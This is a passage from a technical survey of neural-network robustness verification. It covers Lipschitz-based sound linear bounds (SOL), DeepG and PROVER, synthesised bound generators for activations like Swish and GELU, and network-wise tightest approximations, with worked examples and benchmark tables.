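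A function has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For the sigmoid L is 0.25, its slope at zero. Suppose two samples lie a distance h apart and the chord between them has slope m. The curve can climb from the left sample no faster than L, and it has to get back down to the right sample no faster than L. It therefore stays under a tent whose peak is

h(L² − m²)/(2L)

above the chord. This is at most Lh/2, when the chord is flat.

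In the LinSyn example, the candidate line for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] passed through the samples at 0.25 and 1.5 with slope 0.2043. The Lipschitz formula gives 0.052, so raising the line by that much makes it sound between those samples. The curve rises only 0.016 above the original line, and the second-derivative limit used for LinSyn, Mh²/8, gives 0.019. Halving the sample spacing h halves the Lipschitz estimate but quarters the second-derivative limit.

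SOL uses a version of the argument that works for any number of variables. It divides R into cubic cells with a sample at the centre of each. Let δ be the distance from a cell's centre to its farthest point. Over that distance, f can rise by at most Lδ and the candidate bound can fall by at most |a|δ. With one variable, |a| is at most L, because samples on both sides of x_c limit the line's slope and no chord is steeper than L. So if the line is at least 2Lδ above the curve at the sample, it doesn't fall below the curve anywhere in the cell. With more variables, the factor 2 becomes 1 + G, where G depends on the shape of the region and the positions of the samples.

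If |f″| is at most M, f stays within Mδ²/2 of its tangent at the sample s, so a clearance of |f′(s) − a|δ + Mδ²/2 at s is also enough. SOL uses the smaller of the two required clearances. The one based on M matters most where the bound touches the curve, because the slopes f′(s) and a are nearly equal there.

### Choosing new samples

SOL repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear program for the current samples.
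2. Find each cell's shortfall, the clearance it requires minus the clearance it has.
3. If no shortfall exceeds ε/V, where V is the volume of R, raise the bound by ε/V and stop. Otherwise, split every cell whose shortfall is larger into 2^d smaller cells and start again.

The guarantee follows from comparing the bounds' heights at the centre. The linear program enforces only some of the constraints, so its solution is never higher there than the optimal bound. The raised bound is sound, so it is never lower there than the optimal bound. The raised bound is ε/V above the linear program's solution, so its volume is within ε of the minimum.

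For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the best possible height at the midpoint, 1.25, is 0.7773. Starting from four equal cells and raising the line by the largest shortfall after each round gives:

| Samples | Height before raising | Height after raising | Guaranteed limit on excess area | Actual excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7625 | 0.8070 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 0.7735 | 0.7849 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
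| 8 | 0.7764 | 0.7792 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Only the two cells next to the touching point need splitting. Each round adds two samples and cuts the guaranteed excess to about a quarter, so 20 samples are enough for ε = 10⁻⁵. Equal cells over the whole interval would take about 570 samples, or about half a million without the condition on the second derivative.

### What the guarantee assumes, and what it costs

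The guarantee depends on a correct Lipschitz constant. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish and log-log all have one, but a function with a jump does not. An expert still has to supply the constant, which is much less work than deriving bounds. An underestimate could make the lines unsound. LinSyn's final check with dReal would catch an unsound line, but SOL has no such check.

The process always ends because cells smaller than a critical size, proportional to ε, can't have too large a shortfall. In the worst case it needs on the order of ε^(−d) samples and, because it may add only a few per round, ε^(−2d) time. A linear function is one of the hard cases because its optimal bound touches it everywhere, so SOL has to shrink every cell. When the bound touches the function at only a few points and the function curves away from it there, on the order of log(1/ε) samples are enough to verify the bound.

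Halving ε multiplies the worst-case time by 4^d, which is 4 for an ordinary activation function and 16 for an LSTM product of two variables. Biktairov and Deshmukh expect the typical time to grow only as a power of log(1/ε) in any dimension, but their experiments only use functions of one variable.

### Two earlier methods that sampled and corrected

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value as an image rotates, shifts or changes size. Each value is a complicated function of parameters such as the rotation angle φ, and bounding each operation in that function separately loses precision, as it does for Swish. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, compared with 14% for hand-written rules for the individual operations.

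One DeepG example follows a single pixel as the image rotates by up to 45 degrees. DeepG samples five random angles and solves a linear program to get the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which is sound only at the samples. It then splits the interval of angles into pieces. On each piece, the line's violation is at most its value at the middle plus a Lipschitz constant times half the width. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the highest upper bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance, here 0.02, of the largest violation found. The search returns 0.08, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10, the sum of this violation and the tolerance, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

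SOL's cells work in much the same way, but DeepG uses its pieces only to decide how far to shift the bounds, and the samples in its linear program stay fixed. Balunović and colleagues prove that the bounds approach the optimum, up to the tolerance, as the number of samples grows, but the proof doesn't establish how many samples are enough. SOL feeds the new cells back into its linear program, so it can measure how far its bounds are from the optimum.

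High precision also helped DeepG only slightly. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 certified 96.5% of images in 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it certified 98.2% in 46.1 seconds. The larger gains since then have been in speed. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaced the linear program with a closed formula and the repeated splitting with a fixed grid. It certified the same 98% of MNIST images under rotation in 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG, although it ran on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU.

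PROVER, the verifier in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applies the same method to the two products inside LSTMs. It fits a plane to 100 random samples and then computes the shift exactly. For sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), the largest violation must occur at a corner of the rectangle, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. PROVER finds the edge points by solving quadratic equations and the interior points by solving an equation of degree four, so it checks only a handful of points. For sigmoid(x)·y, it only needs to check corners and edges. The shift needs no Lipschitz constant or tolerance, but the algebra is specific to these two functions. On an LSTM that reads MNIST digits, this version of PROVER took 65 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN, and certified larger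 perturbations.

### SOL against LinSyn and hand-written bounds

One run of SOL may solve dozens of linear programs, so Biktairov and Deshmukh first looked for a fast solver. They tested four on 2,000 random problems for each of GELU, log-log and Swish. Each problem had 500 samples, which they say is typical of SOL's final count during verification. That is far more than in the sigmoid example, probably because verification runs start from smaller cells. A simple bisection was fastest by a wide margin. It tries a height at the midpoint and checks whether any line through that point stays on or above all the samples. Samples to the right set a minimum slope and samples to the left set a maximum, so the check takes one pass through the samples. The commercial solver Gurobi was much slower, but bisection works only for functions of one variable.

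They then ran SOL and LinSyn on 1,000 random intervals within [−3, 3] for each function. For tolerances from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, SOL was faster and closer to the optimum on average. At 10⁻⁵, it took a third as long as LinSyn, and its excess over the optimum was a tenth of LinSyn's. SOL's running time grew roughly as the square of log(1/ε), far below the worst case.

For full verification, they put SOL into auto_LiRPA and repeated LinSyn's test on the six image networks:

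| Network | LinSyn: certified fraction | LinSyn: time (s) | SOL, ε = 10⁻³: certified fraction | SOL, ε = 10⁻³: time (s) | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁷: certified fraction | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁷: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 0.72 | 430 | 0.73 | 100 | 0.73 | 310 |
| MNIST, log-log | 0.23 | 450 | 0.23 | 96 | 0.24 | 300 |
| MNIST, Swish | 0.76 | 410 | 0.76 | 100 | 0.76 | 290 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.31 | 580 | 0.31 | 150 | 0.31 | 400 |
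| CIFAR, log-log | 0.69 | 360 | 0.69 | 87 | 0.69 | 160 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.35 | 550 | 0.37 | 150 | 0.37 | 340 |

At the looser tolerance, SOL was about four times as fast as LinSyn. SOL's gains in certified fraction were one or two images per network, too few to mean much. Tightening ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the networks' output intervals by less than 1%. LinSyn's lines were already close to optimal, so guaranteeing tightness brought little improvement, and SOL's practical benefit is speed.

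Biktairov and Deshmukh didn't compare SOL with hand-written bounds for a whole activation function. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the hand-written GELU rule that the verifier α-CROWN now has. SOL's synthesised lines certified 73 of the 100 MNIST images, against 64 for α-CROWN's rule, and 20 against 11 on CIFAR. Tuning α-CROWN's lines by gradient descent raised its counts to 70 and 14, still below SOL's.

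### One line per interval

SOL's guarantee covers one neuron at a time, which may not be enough. Suppose the hidden layer of the small ReLU network from the first section adds 0.1 to both sums, so that x3 and x4 range over [−1.9, 2.1]. The midpoint is now 0.1, where ReLU has slope 1, so the line x is the only optimal lower bound. Using it for both neurons gives y ≥ 2·x1 + 0.2, which can be as low as −1.8. The flat line 0 leaves a larger area between itself and ReLU, but it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Lowering ε doesn't help, because the optimal line itself gives the looser bound on y.

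*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* had identified this limit in its own sampling method and proposed a workaround. PROVER can fit five planes to each product instead of one, using samples from the whole rectangle and from each of the four triangles formed by its diagonals. Any weighted average of sound planes is sound, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the final proof. On one MNIST network, with pixels varying by up to 0.013, PROVER certified 39% of images with single planes and 89% with weighted planes.

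SOL returns one line, and its shift is valid only for that line's slope. To try another slope, a verifier would have to establish soundness again, which Kern and colleagues consider too computationally intensive to do inside gradient descent. Tuning the slopes raised the verification time on the MNIST GELU network from 6.7 to 3,488 seconds for α-CROWN, even though α-CROWN gets each new line from a ready-made rule. Running a search like SOL's for every neuron at every step would take far longer.

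## Example-guided synthesis: learning a bound generator once, and the problem of templates

LinSyn and SOL compute new lines for every neuron and start over for each new image. *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) presents a program that does the slow part once, before any verification. The program takes the formula of an activation function and produces a bound generator function like those experts write by hand. Every network with that activation function can then use the same generator.

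### Soundness for every interval at once

When LinSyn calls dReal, l and u are fixed numbers and x is the only unknown. A generator has to be right for intervals that no verifier has met yet. Write a(l, u) for the slope of its upper line and b(l, u) for the intercept. In the experiments the generator covers all intervals between −10 and 10, so it is sound if

σ(x) ≤ a(l, u)·x + b(l, u) whenever −10 ≤ l ≤ x ≤ u ≤ 10.

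The proof now covers three variables, and the coefficients are functions of two of them. As in SOL, lower lines come from applying the same method to −σ.

In principle a and b could be any functions of l and u, so the program has to restrict its search. Paulsen and Wang describe three conflicting requirements. The set of candidates must be small enough to search in a reasonable time, rich enough to contain tight bounds, and simple enough for a solver to prove sound. A large neural network that outputs a and b directly might come close to the tightest line for every interval, but the solver would have to reason about all of its weights at once. Flat lines at 0 and 1 are easy to prove sound for the sigmoid but too loose to prove much about a network.

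Their compromise is a pair of templates, which are formulas with gaps that the program fills in. Later methods drop templates and search for the whole formula.

### The two templates

The endpoint template draws the line through the curve's two endpoints:

a = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l)
b = σ(l) − a·l + ε

The tangent template draws the tangent at a point t, which a learned function g picks for each interval:

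t = g(l, u)
a = σ′(t)
b = σ(t) − a·t + ε

The constant ε raises the line enough to make it a sound bound. The endpoint template leaves only ε to fill in, while the tangent template also leaves g.

Paulsen and Wang chose these forms because earlier hand-written bounds had always used one or the other. CROWN's sigmoid rules do, as do those in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which finds its tangent points by binary search over a table of precomputed sigmoid values.

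Another reason experts kept arriving at the same two forms is that the tightest line for a differentiable function of one variable always has one of them. As the section on SOL explained, the tightest upper line touches the function's upper hull at the midpoint of [l, u]. If the hull meets the curve there, the line is the tangent at the midpoint. Otherwise the hull is a straight segment at that point, and the line touches the curve at both ends of the segment. If an end lies strictly inside the interval, the line is tangent to the curve there, because it would cross the curve if their slopes differed. If neither end lies inside, the ends are l and u, and the line is the chord. So a perfect g and a perfect choice between the templates would give the tightest line, and any looseness comes from how the program fills the gaps.

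Swish on [−2, 2] uses both forms. The function is convex there, so its tightest upper line is the chord, 0.5x + 0.76, and its tightest lower line is the tangent at the midpoint, 0.5x. These lines enclose an area of about 3.0. Decomposing swish as in the first section gives the lines 0.47x + 0.82 and −0.29x − 0.82, which enclose an area of about 6.5.

### Why the program learns a tangent point

Paulsen and Wang give two reasons for predicting the tangent point rather than a and b directly. A line with predicted coefficients may not touch the curve, whereas a tangent always does. The tangent point also depends almost linearly on l and u over most of the range, while the coefficients are highly nonlinear in them.

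The sigmoid makes the difference plain. On an interval of positive numbers it is concave, and the tightest upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, so t = (l + u)/2 exactly. The coefficients that go with it behave quite differently:

| Interval | Tangent point t | Slope a | Intercept b |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 1 | 0.197 | 0.534 |
| [2, 4] | 3 | 0.045 | 0.817 |
| [4, 6] | 5 | 0.007 | 0.960 |

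A linear model that matched the slopes for [0, 2] and [4, 6] would predict 0.102 for [2, 4], more than twice the correct value, whereas a linear model of t makes no error.

Errors in t also do little harm. Every tangent to a concave curve is a sound upper line, so a poor guess loosens the bound but leaves it sound. For the sigmoid, missing the best tangent point by 0.1 raises the line at the midpoint by at most 0.0005. An error of 0.1 in a predicted intercept would move the whole line by 0.1, half the time in the unsound direction.

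The relation is more complicated when the interval contains zero. The best tangent point t for the sigmoid is then the larger of the midpoint and the point d from CROWN's rule. Once d passes u, the chord replaces the tangent line. Since d depends only on l, the graph of t has a crease where d equals the midpoint. A small ReLU network can fit this crease, but a linear model can't.

### Filling the gaps

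The program first treats each interval [l, u] as a point in a plane, with l on one axis and u on the other, and cuts the plane into square boxes 0.25 wide. One box, for example, holds every interval with l between −1.25 and −1 and u between 3.25 and 3.5. The range from −10 to 10 gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 boxes. In 3,160 of them u is smaller than l, which leaves 3,240 that contain valid intervals. Different boxes can use different templates, and a large ε in one box does not affect the others.

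To choose a template for a box, the program samples intervals from it. For each interval, it draws the endpoint line and checks at sampled values of x whether the curve rises above that line. If it finds no such point in more than half of the intervals, it gives the box the endpoint template. Otherwise, it gives the box the tangent template.

Each tangent box then needs its own g, and g needs training examples. For a sampled interval, the program solves the same kind of linear program as LinSyn to get a line that is tight and probably sound. It searches numerically for a point t where the curve has the line's slope, and it keeps the example only if the tangent at t has nearly the same intercept as the line, to within 0.01. (The published formula for this check lacks a minus sign. The intercept of the tangent is σ(t) − t·σ′(t).)

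The line that LinSyn's four samples gave for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], 0.2043x + 0.5111, would fail this check. The sigmoid has that slope at t = 0.914, where the tangent's intercept is 0.5271. The intercepts differ by 0.016, so the program would discard the example. With 100 samples they would agree closely. The check also catches a wrong answer from the search. The sigmoid has the same slope at t = −0.914, but the tangent there has an intercept of 0.473 and cuts through the curve.

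The program trains two models on the surviving examples: a linear regression, g(l, u) = c₁l + c₂u + c₃, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. It keeps the model with the smaller average error.

None of these steps is rigorous. The sampling can miss a violation, and the trained model can be wrong. Soundness rests on the last step, the computation of ε. With ε set to zero, the program defines the violation

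Δ(l, u, x) = σ(x) − a(l, u)·x − b(l, u),

and asks a tool called IbexOpt for its largest value over all l, u and x in the box with l < u and l ≤ x ≤ u. Like dReal, IbexOpt combines interval arithmetic with repeated splitting, but it returns a number that Δ can't exceed, and that number becomes ε. The answer is already a guarantee, so the line needs no further check of the kind that LinSyn makes.

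The endpoint template causes trouble here because its slope is a quotient, and interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator independently. For the sigmoid on the box where l and u both lie between 0 and 0.25, the true slope is always between 0.246 and 0.25. But u − l can be arbitrarily close to zero, so interval arithmetic gives an unbounded range for the slope. Paulsen and Wang therefore require u − l > 0.01. Even then, the first estimate of the slope runs from about −6.2 to 6.2, and the solver has to split the box many times before the estimate is useful.

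### Looking up a line

During verification, the generator rounds l down and u up to the nearest multiples of 0.25. The two rounded numbers identify the box, and a dictionary returns its template. The lookup time doesn't depend on the number of boxes. The generator then evaluates g if the box needs it, computes a and b, and passes the line to auto_LiRPA, which continues with back-substitution.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use a precomputed table for a different purpose, which is to choose where to split a neuron's input interval. Their verifier, GenBaB, tightens its bounds by splitting the interval in two and bounding each part separately. Before verification, it computes the best splitting point for each (l, u) pair in a grid, and during verification it uses the entry for the nearest pair. The result is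 still sound when that pair differs slightly from the neuron's actual interval, because the interval can be soundly split at any point.

A table of lines can't use the entry for the nearest interval, because that line may be unsound on the actual interval. It could instead store, for each box, a line that is sound on the widest interval in the box. That would avoid the three-variable proof, but the bounds would be looser. For Swish on [−1.9, 1.9], the table would return the lines for [−2, 2], which enclose about 8% more area per unit of width. The relative loss would be much greater for very short intervals. Templates avoid this loss because their lines change continuously with l and u inside a box.

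### What synthesis costs

Paulsen and Wang synthesised generators for five activation functions: Swish; GELU; Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + e^x)); LiSHT, x·tanh(x); and AtanSq, arctan(x)² − x. The table gives the processor time for each step in seconds.

| Function | Choosing templates | Learning g | Computing ε | Boxes with the endpoint template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 81 | 1,762 | 20,815 | 45% |
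| GELU | 104 | 2,113 | 45,504 | 57% |
| Mish | 96 | 2,052 | 38,156 | 45% |
| LiSHT | 83 | 1,650 | 61,910 | 46% |
| AtanSq | 85 | 1,701 | 18,251 | 38% |

The proof of soundness takes between 5 and 17 hours of processor time per function, more than 90% of the total in every case. Learning takes about half an hour. The work is easy to run in parallel, so a full synthesis run takes roughly 40 minutes to a little over two hours on the eight-core machine that Paulsen and Wang used. The templates are so plain because more elaborate ones would lengthen the proof, which is already by far the slowest step.

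### Results on ten networks

The tests followed the LinSyn experiments, with the same pixel changes and the same comparison with auto_LiRPA's decomposition. They used one convolutional network for MNIST and one for CIFAR for each activation function. The last column compares the sizes of the output ranges the two methods proved, so a figure below 1 means the synthesised bounds were tighter.

| Network | auto_LiRPA: certified fraction | auto_LiRPA: time (s) | Synthesised: certified fraction | Synthesised: time (s) | Output size relative to auto_LiRPA |
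|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 | 15 | 0.74 | 195 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 359 | 0.70 | 289 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, Mish | 0.00 | 50 | 0.28 | 236 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0.00 | 15 | 0.11 | 289 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | – | – | 0.16 | 233 | – |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.03 | 69 | 0.35 | 300 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 | 1,217 | 0.29 | 419 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 0.00 | 202 | 0.29 | 363 | 0.17 |
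| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0.00 | 68 | 0.00 | 303 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR, AtanSq | – | – | 0.22 | 347 | – |

auto_LiRPA had no rule for arctan, so it has no results for AtanSq.

Paulsen and Wang's synthesised bounds solved more problems than auto_LiRPA's on seven of the eight networks that both methods could handle, though the paper says they always do. On the eighth, a CIFAR network with LiSHT, neither method certified a single image, even though the synthesised bounds gave an output range about eleven times smaller. A proof requires the lowest possible score of the correct label to exceed the highest possible score of every other label, and even a much smaller range may not meet that condition.

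The output sizes in the table are probably average widths, although Paulsen and Wang define them as volumes of the box that contains the network's ten output scores. Halving each side of a ten-dimensional box reduces its volume by a factor of about 1,000, yet the smallest ratio in the table is 0.09. LinSyn's output intervals on the same kind of network were often two to five times narrower than auto_LiRPA's, which roughly matches the table's ratios if they compare widths.

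### Online against offline

Four networks appear in both sets of experiments, which allows a direct comparison of Paulsen and Wang's online and offline methods. Kern and colleagues later ran both methods on one cluster with four processor cores per run, and the last two columns give the times they measured.

| Network | LinSyn: certified fraction | LinSyn: time (s) | Offline: certified fraction | Offline: time (s) | Re-run, LinSyn: time (s) | Re-run, offline: time (s) |
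|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.76 | 796 | 0.74 | 195 | 1,338 | 115 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.72 | 814 | 0.70 | 289 | 1,345 | 183 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.35 | 1,077 | 0.35 | 300 | 1,747 | 182 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.31 | 1,163 | 0.29 | 419 | 1,803 | 263 |

The offline generator certified one or two images fewer on three networks and the same number on the CIFAR Swish network. It was about three to four times as fast as LinSyn in the original experiments and seven to twelve times as fast in the re-run. The re-run may overstate the speedup, because Kern and colleagues had to replace one of LinSyn's software libraries to get it to run and warn that this may have affected its speed.

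Synthesising the Swish generator took about 47 minutes on eight cores. By the original timings, it saves 10 minutes on each MNIST run of up to 100 images, so it makes up for the synthesis time after five runs. The GELU generator takes longer to synthesise and saves a little less time per run, so it needs about twelve runs.

It is less clear whether the offline approach is still faster than the best online one. SOL at its looser tolerance was about four times as fast as LinSyn on these four networks. That matches or beats the offline generator's lead in the original timings, and SOL needs no preparation. But the offline code could be made faster, since Paulsen and Wang hadn't written it to bound neurons in parallel, as LinSyn does. Looking up a template and evaluating a few formulas ought to take far less time than solving a series of linear programs.

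### Why Mish and LiSHT did badly

The synthesised bounds certified 74% of images on the MNIST Swish network but only 28% with Mish and 11% with LiSHT. The Mish and LiSHT networks could be less robust, or their bounds could be loose. A re-run by Kern and colleagues separates these explanations. They attacked each network by searching for a small change to the image that alters the label. The number of images that survive the attack is an upper limit on how many any verifier could certify. They also ran their own method, which computes a line of nearly the smallest possible area for each interval during verification. The counts below are out of 100 images and come from before any tuning of the lines for the whole network.

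| Network | Offline generator | Lines computed for each interval | Images that survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| MNIST, GELU | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| MNIST, Mish | 28 | 63 | 92 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 11 | 81 | 95 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | 16 | 18 | 88 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 23 | 23 | 61 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 19 | 19 | 60 |
| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0 | 0 | 56 |
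| CIFAR, AtanSq | 14 | 15 | 59 |

(The CIFAR counts are lower than the fractions in the earlier tables because they include the third or so of images that the networks misclassified.)

On eight of the ten networks, the number of images certified with the offline generator is within two of the number certified with lines computed afresh for every interval. On the MNIST networks with Mish and LiSHT, the generator certifies 35 and 70 fewer images, respectively. Those networks are robust on many images that the synthesised bounds can't certify. No method in the comparison certified any images on the CIFAR LiSHT network, even after tuning, so the 0.00 there is not specific to the templates.

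Kern and colleagues looked at individual Mish intervals and found three causes of loose bounds. Sometimes g predicted a poor tangent point, sometimes the interval lay outside [−10, 10], and sometimes the box was too large, so one constant ε had to serve intervals that needed very different lines.

Their example of a large box contains the intervals with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. For [−8.5, −1], the tightest upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, −4.75, and together with the tightest lower line it encloses an area of about 0.9. When u = 0, the tightest upper line is the chord, and every tangent is unsound without a shift. Suppose that g returned the midpoint for every interval in the box. On [−8, 0] it would choose the tangent at −4, which is 0.29 too low at x = 0. The program would have to set ε to at least 0.29. This would also raise the line for [−8.5, −1], which was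 already sound, and increase the enclosed area from 0.9 to about 3.1. A trained g wouldn't behave exactly like this, but the ε needed at one end of the box would still loosen the bounds at the other.

In a box 0.25 wide, [−8.5, −1] would share its ε with intervals whose midpoint tangents are all sound, so it would need no shift. Paulsen and Wang state that they used that width in all their experiments, but the box in the example is 1 wide. It comes from their published code, *Artifact* (2022), and the re-run of that code reproduced all five of the original MNIST fractions exactly. It therefore seems likely that at least some of the published results used boxes 1 wide, and that narrower ones would have certified more images for Mish. The narrower boxes would also have taken longer to prove sound, since sixteen of them replace each box 1 wide.

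Wide neuron intervals probably add to the problem. All the large losses are on MNIST, where the pixels vary by eight times as much as on CIFAR and the intervals are presumably wider. A loose line in an early layer widens the intervals in later layers, some of which may then fall outside the generator's range.

### Narrow intervals, wide intervals and functions of two inputs

A hand-written rule such as the one for ReLU holds for every l and u, but a synthesised generator is guaranteed to hold only where IbexOpt has proved it. The proof doesn't cover very small or very large input intervals.

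The minimum width of 0.01 excludes very short intervals, which do occur. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and each can vary by 1/255 in either direction, a neuron in the first layer has an interval narrower than 0.01 whenever the absolute values of its weights sum to less than about 1.3. Paulsen and Wang don't say what their generator does in this case. Widening the interval to just over 0.01 before the lookup would be safe, because a line that is sound on an interval is sound on every part of it, and the loss of precision would be tiny.

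Intervals that reach beyond −10 or 10 are a more serious problem. Paulsen and Wang describe the fallback as decomposition in one place and as dReal's interval bounds in another, and both are loose. For Swish on [−11, 11], a single pass of interval arithmetic gives the output range [−11, 11], which encloses an area of 484, while the tightest lines, 0.5x and 0.5x + 5.5, enclose 121. On [−10, 10] the tightest lines enclose 100, so widening a neuron's interval from [−10, 10] to [−11, 11] could increase the area between its bounds almost fivefold. Extending the range to [−20, 20] would take four times as many boxes, but most of the extra ones would be easy. Functions such as Swish and Mish are almost straight that far from zero, so larger boxes would work there.

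The method doesn't extend well to functions of several inputs, such as the products inside LSTMs. A generator for a function of two inputs depends on four numbers, the endpoints of both intervals. With the same range and box width, the 6,400 boxes become 6,400², about 41 million, or 10.5 million without those in which an upper endpoint is smaller than its lower one. If each took as long as an average Swish box, the proofs alone would take about two years of processor time, and each would be harder because it would cover six variables instead of three. The endpoint template has no obvious counterpart either, because a plane that matches the function at three corners of a rectangle will usually miss it at the fourth. LinSyn avoids the problem because it considers only the rectangle it is given, and it certified LSTMs with the same procedure as for Swish.

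## Tuning bounds for the whole network instead of for one neuron

LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided generator all minimise the area between one neuron's function and its bounds, which can leave the bound on the network's output loose. This can happen even in a network with a single ReLU.

Suppose a network outputs y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x in [−2, 1]. A skip connection, which carries a value around the ReLU, can supply the −0.5x term. The output equals −0.5x when x is negative and 0.5x when x is positive, so its true minimum is 0, at x = 0.

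A verifier that replaces ReLU with the lower line αx gets y ≥ (α − 0.5)x, so its lower bound on y is the minimum of (α − 0.5)x over [−2, 1].

| Slope α | Area between the line and ReLU | Lower bound on y | Input that gives the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | x = 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.25 | x = 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | every x |
| 0.75 | 1.625 | −0.5 | x = −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | x = −2 |

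Slope 0 gives the smallest area and an output bound of −0.5. Slope 0.5 encloses two and a half times as much area but gives the exact minimum. Area weights every x in the interval equally, while the output bound depends on the line only at the input where the bound is lowest.

If the output were ReLU(x) + 0.5x instead, slope 0 would be best, because it gives the exact lower bound, −1. So the best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, and a method that handles one neuron at a time can't take that into account.

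### Network-wise tightness

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found the same problem in practice. They tested three sets of hand-written lines for the sigmoid on 20 existing networks, with 100 images each. For each image they computed the certified radius, the largest pixel change for which the verifier can prove that the label stays the same. The lines from VeriNet, which minimise area, gave the largest average radius on 13 networks, and those from another tool, DeepCert, gave the largest on the other seven.

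Their worked example amounts to proving that

y = 7·σ(x1 + x2) − σ(x1 − x2)

is positive when σ is the sigmoid and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Each sigmoid's input then ranges over [−2, 2]. Two pairs of lines are available on that interval. The pair with the least area is 0.204x + 0.473 and 0.204x + 0.527. The other pair consists of the tangents at the two endpoints, 0.105x + 0.329 and 0.105x + 0.671, and encloses about six times as much area.

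| Lower line for the first sigmoid | Upper line for the second sigmoid | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Least area | Least area | −0.08 |
| Endpoint tangent | Endpoint tangent | 0.16 |
| Endpoint tangent | Least area | 0.31 |

(The published figure for the middle row is 0.177, apparently because of rounding.) The true minimum is 0.33, at x1 = x2 = −1. At that point the first sigmoid's input is −2, the left end of its interval, so the best lower line is one that meets the curve there. The second sigmoid's input is 0, the midpoint of its interval, so the best upper line is the one that is lowest there, which also has the least area. Applying the same rule to both neurons therefore doesn't give the best result.

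Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore define tightness at the output. A linear approximation of a network is network-wise tightest if, for every output label, no other linear approximation gives a higher minimum for the lower bound or a lower maximum for the upper bound. It follows that such an approximation proves every robustness property that any other one proves. The definition covers all labels at once, but the two ReLU examples show that different outputs can need different lines for the same neuron, so a verifier must be able to choose the lines separately for each output.

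Computing the tightest approximation is a non-convex problem, so a search that always moves uphill can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. One reason it is non-convex is that back-substitution through two layers multiplies the slopes chosen in one by the slopes chosen in the other, and a product of two unknowns is not a convex function. The other is that the lines in an early layer determine the input intervals of later neurons, and therefore which lines are sound there. Zhang, Wu and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for the general problem, but they solve it for two kinds of network.

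### Two kinds of network with a provable optimum

In a network with one hidden layer, both complications disappear. The hidden neurons' intervals are computed directly from the input box, so they don't depend on the verifier's lines, and for any fixed input the output bound is linear in the lines' coefficients. The minimum of that bound over all inputs is therefore a concave function of the coefficients, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

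The algorithm for this case first checks whether the chord is a sound bound on one side of the curve. If so, the algorithm keeps the chord and tunes only the tangent on the other side. If the chord is unsound on both sides, the algorithm tunes two tangents. In the example above, the first sigmoid's lower line may touch the curve anywhere from −2 to −0.917, and the second sigmoid's upper line anywhere from 0.917 to 2. Gradient descent moves both touching points until the output bound stops improving. The best points, −2 and 0.917, give the mixed pair in the last row of the table.

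On a small convolutional sigmoid network for MNIST, this raised the average certified radius from 0.044 with DeepCert's lines to 0.071, but increased the time per image from 0.06 to 0.56 seconds.

The other solvable case is a network in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and the first-layer weights leaving any one input all have the same sign. Raising an input then either raises every neuron or lowers every neuron. All neurons reach their lowest values at the same corner of the input box and their highest values at the opposite corner. The output range depends only on the height of each neuron's lower line at l and the height of its upper line at u. Zhang, Wu and colleagues choose the lines with the least area among those that meet the curve at these points. Their tool, NeWise, computes the lines from a formula, without a search.

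However, interval arithmetic is a simpler way to get the same output range. When all neurons reach their minimum at the same corner, it makes no error, so tracking an interval for each neuron gives the exact range of each output. The paper's proof relies on this fact. The result correctly identifies the best lines for such networks, but lines are least useful for these networks when the verifier bounds each output separately.

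They are not very accurate classifiers either. The non-negative networks in the experiments reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR.

### What the 251% measures

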